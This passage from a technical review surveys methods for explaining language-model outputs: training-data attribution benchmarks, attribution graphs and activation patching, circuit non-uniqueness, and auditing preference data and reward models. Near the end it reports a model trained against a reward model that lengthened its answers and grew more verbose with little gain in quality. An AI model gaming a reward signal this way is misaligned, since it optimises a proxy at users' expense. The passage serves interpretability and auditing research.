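The methods may not be entirely at fault, because the models didn't depend much on sentences that named both entities. When the researchers removed these sentences, along with sentences naming just one entity if it was fairly rare, the Wikipedia model's accuracy on the 3,221 facts with enough support in its data fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. A model may guess a capital from how often a city's name occurs, or from sentences about other capitals. Many of the grammatical misses also look relevant. "The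 boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". These connections are plausible but unproven, because the researchers found them by inspecting the results and didn't remove such sentences and train again.

BM25 found the reflexives perfectly, probably because the two sentences in a pair differ only in a word like "himself", which is the word to search for. It matched the best attribution method on questions and did worse on everything else. Its poor result on facts is partly due to the test's design. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared words and leaves BM25 searching for "France". It did much better when the researchers used only the correct sentence.

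K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while comparing gradients without correcting for curvature always did worst. These models are small, but facts aren't obviously easier to trace in larger ones. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and documents supporting a fact were among the 500 top-ranked documents in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

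### Invented facts

A model trained on web text could have learned a real fact from almost anywhere. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by inventing facts. For their benchmark, CATT, they fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on functions with made-up names, each of which always returns one particular made-up symbol. In a separate task, they taught it sorting rules, such as sending luggage with a red strap to the "Birch" queue and all other luggage to "Cedar".

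They varied the number of documents that teach each fact from 1 to 50, in styles such as tutorials, test suites and cheat sheets. The test questions use wording that the documents avoid. One version of the function task adds distractors, which are one-line texts that copy a question's wording and end in the right symbol but are about a different function. For a fact with $N$ documents, *recall* is the share of them that a method ranks in its top $N$.

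| Method | Functions, 1 document per fact | Functions, 50 documents per fact | Functions with distractors, average | Sorting rules, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| TRAK with less compression | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Product of gradients | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
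| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

TRAK's fall from 0.88 to 0.07 is partly due to compression. The standard version reduces each gradient to 4,000 numbers, and with about 127,000, recall fell only to 0.51. Yu and colleagues also trained all these function models for roughly 1,000 steps, so the model read each document 200 times when a fact had one document but only 4 times when it had 50. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of having more documents. BM25 had an easy task because each function's name is a unique word that appears in both the question and the right documents, but the gradient methods still missed this explicit link.

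### Why confident predictions lose their signal

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the training loss. For a token that the model predicts with probability $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$, also called *cross-entropy*. Let $u = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of the token. Then $-\ln p = \ln(1+e^{-u})$, and the slope of this with respect to $u$ is $-(1-p)$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla(-\ln p) = (1-p)\,\nabla(-u)$$

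The cross-entropy gradient points in the same direction as the log-odds gradient but is $1-p$ times as long, which is half the length at $p = 0.5$ and a hundredth at $p = 0.99$. After fine-tuning, the model may confidently predict the symbol that a function returns, in which case the token that states the fact adds almost nothing to the document's score. The score is also an average over about 240 tokens, most of which have little to do with the fact.

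The fix is to use $-u$ as the loss when computing the gradients and to average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one model, for functions with distractors and 50 documents per fact, the plain product of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Averaging only ten tokens raised recall to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Together, the two changes improved six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points, averaged over all the tasks.

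The fix worked less well on the sorting rules, where EK-FAC reached 0.55 and no other gradient method exceeded 0.35. TrackStar's recall with distractors was still only 0.13. Someone investigating a real model also has no known answers to use in choosing the number of tokens. The benchmark covers only one-token answers, and its fine-tuned models are unusual. The three that the researchers tested scored between 20 and 34 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 49.5 per cent for the original model.

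Log-odds scores also have a theoretical drawback, because they no longer estimate what the influence formula was designed to estimate. The model was trained on cross-entropy, and under that loss a token it already predicts with 99 per cent confidence has little effect on the finished model's parameters. Log-odds scores may work because they restore credit for the effect the token had earlier in training, but only retraining can show whether that credit is justified.

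### Supporting documents that hardly matter

Yu and colleagues tested attribution methods on an existing set of 1.56 million training examples about real facts, with annotations that identify the examples stating each fact. They chose 50 facts that a 300-million-parameter model had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it selected and trained the model again.

| Examples removed | Share of each fact's annotated examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts, in points |
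|---|---|---|
| Chosen by TRAK | 13% | 8 |
| Chosen by TRAK with log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC | 17% | 30 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC with log-odds and ten tokens | 28% | 46 |
| Chosen by BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 |

The log-odds scores pick out examples that have more effect on the model. But removing every example that states the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, and filtering also had little effect on facts in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment. A method can therefore score highest on a retrieval test by finding documents that contributed little to the model's accuracy.

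A large fall in accuracy is ambiguous too. Removing the examples chosen with log-odds also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type by 8 to 15 points, probably because some of those examples taught the model what sort of answer a question calls for rather than the answer itself. Those examples did influence the model, but identifying them doesn't help someone who wants to know where it got a particular date.

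### A harsher verdict

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. In one experiment, they fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on a mix of harmful and harmless examples, then checked whether the example with the highest influence on a harmful answer was harmful. When half the examples were harmful, three influence methods picked a harmful one for 92.5 to 95 per cent of Llama's answers. When 8 per cent were harmful, they did so for at most 7.3 per cent, no better than a random pick. Comparing the model's activations on the training example and the answer succeeded for 97.7 per cent.

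This test assumes that harmful examples caused the harmful answers, and the researchers didn't remove individual examples to check. Comparing activations is good at matching texts of the same kind, which is enough to score well on this test. In CATT, where matching the kind of text isn't enough, the same method's average recall was at most 0.14. Li and colleagues trained new models on the examples each method selected, and the selections based on activations gave better results on two of three tasks. This shows that the examples were useful for training, but doesn't establish that they caused the original answers.

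One of Li and colleagues' three explanations for the failures is that damping may outweigh the curvature, so that the full formula does little more than compare gradients. This fits their results, in which methods with and without curvature performed similarly. But K-FAC clearly outperformed plain gradients in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, which suggests that damping doesn't always have this effect. Li and colleagues also found that the scores fluctuated during fine-tuning, which makes it hard to know when to compute them.

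Their most fundamental objection is that changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 0.24 percentage points after the harmless data and 90.7 after the harmful data. This result supports the objection less than it seems to, because the influence formula accounts for the direction of the shift as well as its length, so two equally long shifts can have very different predicted effects.

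### Following the training run, and comparing methods

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that follow the training run against a strict form of leave-one-out retraining, which repeats the same run but skips one example at one step. For a GPT-2 model trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, the usual formula for plain gradient steps gave a rank correlation between predicted and actual effects of only 0.37 to 0.48. A new formula that accounts for AdamW raised it to between 0.73 and 0.84. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the new formula raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

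In further tests on small image classifiers, the estimates got worse with larger training steps and with more training after the example, because small errors accumulate with each step. If language models behave the same way, the estimates will be least reliable for text used early in a long pretraining run.

Different methods also give different answers for the same model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's activations, a separate model's text embeddings, or shared words. Scores from methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately, and scores from methods that used different kinds agreed little. This pattern was similar across models but varied with the task. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that each kind of information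 captures a different notion of influence, though the low agreement doesn't show which method is right. Someone who switches from gradients to word overlap to save computing time may therefore be measuring a different kind of influence.

### Random seeds

Random variation between training runs is another source of doubt. Before removing any data, Yu and colleagues retrained their 300-million-parameter model on the full dataset with eight new random seeds. The original model had answered all 50 test facts correctly, but the retrained models answered between 80 and 92 per cent. On average, they lost seven facts, which an attribution method could not have explained because the training data was the same. An earlier version of this test assumed a baseline of 100 per cent, so it would have counted this loss as an effect of removing examples.

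Attribution scores also vary between models that differ only in the order of their training data. In CATT, LoGra's recall across three such models averaged 0.54 (standard deviation 0.30) on one task with distractors, even with the fix.

Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed, and their full and filtered models read the data in different orders. In the Wikipedia experiment, the full model knew 261 facts that the filtered model didn't. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, or about 100 facts, which implies that the filtered model knew roughly 160 facts that the full model got wrong. The researchers attribute such gains to weaker competition between answers. For example, a model trained without the sentences about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the Czech capital. But some of the differences between the models may be due to chance. If so, some of the 261 facts never depended on the removed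 sentences, and the attribution methods were wrongly penalized for not linking those facts to them.

Averaging over several seeds would reduce this noise, but a person affected by a deployed model's answer wants to know about the one run that produced it.

### Using attribution to choose training data

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues for a use of attribution that doesn't require every score to be right. Developers would look for properties that influential documents share, turn these into rules for selecting data, and test the rules on new data. The paper reports no new experiments.

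Their main example is a study by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to trace toxic output in a small model. Removing the 10 per cent of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The researchers then suppressed about 2 per cent of individual tokens during pretraining, which cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level in models with up to a billion parameters. As with CATT, a document's average score can hide the tokens that matter, and here retraining confirmed the benefit of targeting them.

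The example doesn't yet support the larger claim. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers tested the token selections on the same corpus they came from, and that nobody has shown that the selections beat a lightweight toxicity classifier when the compute used to calculate influence is counted. That compute can be substantial. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, computing EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores for 5,000 documents took about 39 hours on one GPU, while BM25 took about six seconds on a CPU. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if rules derived from attribution don't beat such less compute-intensive methods on new data with the same total compute. They add that even if the rules do perform better, improved results from a change to the data wouldn't prove that the explanation behind the change was correct.

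## Tracing an output through the model's internal steps

Component attribution looks in a model's activations for intermediate steps, such as working out "Texas" to get from "Dallas" to "Austin". Even a correct list of influential training documents wouldn't show whether the model took such a step.

### Adding up direct contributions

At each token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own output to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix, the *unembedding*, to get the logits. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too:

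$$z_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_c u_i\cdot o_c$$

Here $o_c$ is what component $c$ added to the stream, $u_i$ is the row of the unembedding for token $i$, and $\sigma$ is the scale the model uses to normalise the stream before this last step. *Direct logit attribution* credits each component with its own term of the sum. To explain why the model wrote "Austin" rather than "Houston", a researcher replaces $u_i$ with the difference between the two tokens' rows.

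Apart from small constants, the terms add up exactly, and a single run provides all of them. But they measure only each component's direct contribution to the logits. If one layer writes "Texas" into the residual stream and a later layer turns it into "Austin", the first layer may score close to zero even though the answer depends on it.

### Swapping activations between runs

*Activation patching* also captures indirect effects. An experimenter runs the model on a second prompt, such as one with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the first prompt again, overwrites one component's activation with the saved one, and lets the rest of the model compute as usual. The usual measure is the difference between two logits, here "Austin" minus "Sacramento". Suppose this difference is 4 for the Dallas prompt and −4 for the Oakland prompt. If overwriting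 one layer's output at the city's name lowers it from 4 to −1, that change accounts for 5 of the 8 points between the prompts.

The choice of replacement value can decide the result, as it does when researchers delete words. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the correct option's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals hardly changed the lead. Their activations were nearly constant, typically varying by 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53. The answer depended on this steady signal, but there was no evidence that it carried information specific to Paris. An experimenter who only compared zeroing these neurons with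 zeroing random ones could easily have concluded that they store the fact.

Patching can also understate a component's role, because later layers sometimes compensate for a disabled part. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect.

### Estimating the swap from a gradient

Exact patching takes a separate run for every component. The smallest GPT-2 model has 36,864 neurons outside its attention layers, so testing each of them at every position of a ten-token prompt would take almost 370,000 runs. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from the two ordinary runs and one backward pass:

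$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $a$ is the activation in the original run, and $a'$ is the activation from the second prompt. The formula is gradient times input again, with the second prompt as the baseline.

The estimate fails when the slope changes between $a$ and $a'$. Suppose a later step caps the activation at 1, so that $m = \min(a,1)$. If $a$ is 3 and $a'$ is 0, the swap lowers $m$ by 1, but the estimate is zero because the slope at 3 is zero. If $a$ is 0.9 and $a'$ is 4, the estimate is +3.1 but the true change is +0.1. The first kind of error, missing a real effect, occurs in attention when a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, because a small change then barely affects its output. It also occurs when a swap would switch on a neuron that was inactive in the original run. Like any set of separate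 scores, the estimates also don't show what happens when several components change together.

Averaging the slope over points between $a$ and $a'$, as integrated gradients does, corrects both toy errors but takes more computation. Researchers can also use the rough estimate to choose which neurons to test. In his larger models, Yavuz ranked the neurons by the formula and then ran real interventions on the top 300.

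### From neurons to features

Each layer of a transformer usually has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, processes each position separately with thousands of neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit for an explanation. This is probably because models represent many more concepts than they have neurons.

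A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activations in terms of features that are easier to label. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, which presents a software package for this kind of work, give the formulas:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first turns the activations $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, often 32 times as long as $h$, and the function $f$ sets negative values to zero. The second approximately rebuilds $h$ from $z$. Training reduces the error in this approximation while keeping the number of active features small, so for any one token almost all of $z$ is zero. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

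A *transcoder* uses the same two formulas as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates a step of the computation rather than only describing a state. Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

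### SHAP scores for features

Once a model's activations are expressed as a list of features, researchers can score those features with the same attribution methods they use for words. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, checked such scores against interventions. They trained small classifiers to predict whether a film-review sentence was positive from the features of a sparse autoencoder at one layer of GPT-2. They scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input, then changed each feature inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful".

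For the nonlinear classifier, the three methods' rankings of 116 features correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. SHAP's correlation with the size of the real effects was only 0.28, and its correlation with their direction was −0.16, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The scores explain the added classifier, but the interventions test GPT-2, so some of this mismatch may come from the two using the same features differently rather than from errors in SHAP.

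Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to change the sentiment at a known point. They either appended a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then tested whether the scores picked out the features whose activation had changed, using the AUROC, the probability that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions, although GPT-2's preference between the two words moved in the right direction for 77 per cent of the deletions. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, so attribution detects a signal's presence better than its absence.

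The gap could also come from where the edits fall in the sentence. The activations came from the last token, and an appended clause changes the end of the sentence, while a deleted word may be far from it. SHAP scores averaged over many sentences also reached 0.792, so the good result may mostly reflect which features generally matter for sentiment. The experiment used one small model, one layer and one task, so it gives a reason to check feature scores by intervention but is only weak evidence of how accurate they usually are.

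### Building an attribution graph

A *circuit* is a set of internal parts and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. An *attribution graph* is an estimate of the circuit behind one output. Unlike a ranked list of features, it includes estimated connections between them.

To build one, Ameisen and colleagues construct a substitute for the model that fits a single prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to an image generator, lists the three changes this requires:

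- The transcoder replaces every MLP, and a fixed error term makes up whatever it got wrong on this prompt.
- The attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from the others, stay at the values they had in the real run.
- The scales used for normalisation stay fixed too.

The error terms guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model, so the match is no evidence that the two work the same way. Without the error terms, a transcoder for an 18-layer research model reproduced the model's most likely next token for only half of the test prompts.

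With everything else frozen, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ combines all the linear routes between them, including those through attention. Take an invented example in which the feature "say Austin" gets 4 × 0.5 = 2 from "Texas", 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from "say a capital" and 0.3 from an error term. Its input is 3.5. If "Texas" fell to zero, the graph predicts an input of 1.5, provided that the attention patterns and the error would have stayed the same.

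The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so it needs pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every contribution and rescales the contributions so that those entering each node sum to one. "Texas" then has 57 per cent of the influence on "say Austin". The algorithm next adds up each node's influence along all routes to the output, using the same series that CAGE uses for sentences, and keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the total. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes. For one prompt, a pruned graph with 236 nodes accounted for 87 per cent of the input to the important nodes, and one with 55 nodes accounted for 70 per cent. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand to produce the diagrams they publish.

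Finally, they suppress or strengthen groups of features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph. These tests are weak evidence for direct connections because, with attention frozen, a change to one feature is nearly certain to have the predicted direct effect on the next. Both the prediction and the effect follow from the same fixed weights. The tests are more informative about whether the effect carries on to later features and the output. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the first. In a broader test, the original and substitute models responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew over the following layers, so a graph is more reliable for a short chain of steps than for a long one.

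### The Dallas graph

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found groups of features for "Dallas", "capital" and "Texas", and others that promote particular outputs, which they labelled "say a capital" and "say Austin". One chain of connections runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". A shortcut from "Dallas" towards "Austin" bypasses "Texas".

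The intervention results were mostly consistent with this account. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" itself led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

To change the answer to "Sacramento", the researchers took the "California" features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features instead. A model that had only memorised "Austin" should not have switched to California's capital.

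The swap doesn't measure how much the route through Texas contributed to the original answer. Ameisen and colleagues write that they often have to set features to negative values, or activate new ones well above their usual strength, before the output changes. Some swaps with places other than US states needed a stronger intervention. The experiment shows that the model has a step that can map a state to its capital, and the graph indicates that the model used this step alongside the shortcut.

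### What the graphs leave out

Frozen attention is one of the main reasons most prompts didn't yield a satisfying graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active after the correct option, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The model did this in its attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

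OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has extended the graphs to cover attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes how the team also replaces the attention layers with a larger set of simple heads, few of which are active at once. For each head, the tool lists the pairs of features that made one token attend to another. It works on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. The announcement includes a new version of the Dallas graph but no interventions to test it.

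Another approach changes the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. Explaining 90 per cent of the attention behind a connection in the graph then took 16 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. These explanations apply to the altered model, so they are more useful to a developer willing to deploy it than to someone investigating an existing model.

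Error terms are the second gap. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a trace stops when it reaches one. In one example, 61 per cent of the influence on the output led back to the words of the prompt and the rest began at error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37 per cent led back to the prompt. When the researchers used a request for malware disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. This is a serious weakness for safety work, which often concerns unusual prompts. Better transcoders help a little. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) keeps the total number of active features the same but lets the number in each layer vary. This raised the share that avoids error terms by 0.04 compared with a fixed number per layer.

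An attribution graph also shows only active features, although an answer can depend on inactive ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers had to compare that prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", which activates the "can't answer" features.

The most important limit on explaining decision logic is that each graph describes only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them, even though the behaviour is simple. They got furthest with sums of two numbers below 100, where they could run all 10,000 problems and chart each feature exactly. For 36 + 59, one set of features worked out the last digit and another the approximate size of the total. When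 they suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, which has the last digit expected if both numbers ended in 9 (9 + 9 = 18). By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92 (6 + 6 = 12), but the model answered 91.

The researchers also found labelling errors when they studied sums. From sample texts alone, they had labelled a feature "the total ends in 5" when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9". They could correct the label only because they had the full chart, and nobody has such a chart for refusals or flattery. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling and traces the model's own neurons, which avoids the transcoder's errors. Automatic labels still depend on the contexts and effects that the software examines, so they also need testing on new inputs.

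### Reading words from the activations

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a different way to look at the intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations into words that they make the model more likely to write, now or later. Direct logit attribution applies the unembedding to an early layer's output as if no later layer would transform it. The lens first multiplies the residual stream by a matrix that stands for the average effect of the later layers:

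$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The average covers a thousand prompts, all positions $t$, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Applying the unembedding to $J_\ell h_\ell$ gives a ranked list of words.

While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. On code with a bug, the list showed that the model had noticed the error while reading. The paper uses the term *J-space* for the part of the activations that a few such words can describe. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning, which suggests that the J-space contributes to that reasoning.

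The lens is easier to read than a graph with hundreds of nodes, but it doesn't show which part of the prompt produced a word on its list or what output that word led to. Researchers would still need an intervention to establish a step like "Texas". The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Because of the averaging, it can miss an effect that an activation has only in one unusual context.

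### Different circuits for the same answer

An intervention can confirm that a circuit affects the output, but another circuit might pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms passed the causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of the activations.

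Yavuz looked for the same problem in pretrained language models. He started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a 32-billion-parameter model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Simba is the intermediate step in the riddle, which leads from the film to its hero and then to Scar. The change shows that the group matters, but not that the model needs all 18 neurons or that removing a different group wouldn't have the same effect.

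He wrote similar two-step questions for three models with one to two billion parameters. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and overwrote them with their activations from the first half of the question, such as who the film's main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For *The Lion King*, between four and eight neurons were enough to change the preference, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it.

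The neurons' effects mostly added up, so any subset with a large enough total could overcome the model's lead for the original answer. A small lead takes fewer neurons to overcome, which probably explains why separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the lead was small and only 4 of 13 where it was larger. Two such subsets may be parts of one mechanism spread over many neurons. Their existence refutes the claim that these particular four neurons are *the* cause, but not the claim that the model represents Simba on the way to Scar. That second claim is still somewhat uncertain, because activations from unrelated questions also cut the lead substantially. Part of the effect therefore came from disrupting the original answer and had nothing to do with Simba.

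The choice of tool also adds ambiguity. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with separate transcoders for each layer has a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapses them into the first layer and is easier to read. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it also hides a loop that the original model may use, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other.

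One reply is to demand more of an explanation than a single successful intervention. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria, which would eliminate some candidates. Another reply is that uniqueness may not matter for every purpose. Two circuits that predict the same outputs for every prompt and intervention of interest are equally useful. Where their predictions differ, an experimenter can test that case and discard the circuit that fails. This requires circuits that make predictions beyond the prompt they came from. Yavuz's groups still worked when he rephrased the same question, but their effects were much weaker on other two-step questions, so they weren't a general rule for answering them.

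## Auditing preference data and reward models

A circuit can show how a model produces a flattering reply, but not why training made such replies common. To investigate that, an auditor can examine the preference data, the reward model trained on it, and the reinforcement learning that used the reward model's scores to shape the model's behaviour.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Most reward models rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison. It converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

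$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the probability for the higher-reward answer to 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. The training loss is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the reward model gave to the choice the person made. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves them unchanged. A reward of 3 therefore means little until an auditor compares it with the reward for another answer to the same prompt.

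Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer that the model writes, and $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage. The logarithm is the penalty for drifting from the starting point, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The best possible solution is

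$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Developers usually set $\beta$ well below 1, so dividing by it magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose people choose a bulleted answer over an equally good one in prose 55 per cent of the time. The reward gap is then $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. If the starting model uses bullets in half its answers and $\beta$ is 1, training raises the share to 55 per cent, matching people's preference. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 the share is 88 per cent, and with 0.05 it is 98 per cent, even if no annotator strongly preferred bullets. Real training runs may not reach this ideal solution, but they push in the same direction.

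In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to raise its score from a reward model based on Mistral 7B. Its average answer grew from 274 to 331 words. Another language model rated the answers for unnecessary verbosity, which rose from 0.53 to 0.74, and for quality, which hardly changed, from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10.

### What annotators preferred

An auditor who suspects a particular trait can count how often the preferred answer has it. Finding traits that nobody suspected is harder. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use a procedure with three steps:

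1. They turn both answers in a pair into embeddings, here lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a whole text, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder with 32 features rewrites these differences, using about four features per pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate with its values.
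3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in length stays the same.

The first two steps don't use the annotators' choices, so developers can run them before paying for any labels. They show what the dataset can measure. If both answers to every question are equally formal, the data can't show whether people like formality. PRISM and Community Alignment both told annotators to start conversations about values, but the answers they collected vary in different ways. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's came from one model that had to produce four answers with diverse values, and they differ more in content.

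The researchers analysed seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some results for five of them. LMArena is a website where visitors compare chatbots, HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the Reddit data uses readers' preferences between comments.

| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
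| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

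Some of these preferences conflict. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, and an ordinary reward model cannot represent the disagreement. Annotators also disagree within a dataset. In Community Alignment, they strongly favoured lists overall, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs.

The sustainability result shows how easily an auditor could misread such a table. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The regression gives each trait one average effect across all prompts, so it can't separate a dislike of the topic from a dislike of digressions. A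 reward model could also fail to separate them and penalise the topic even where it is relevant.

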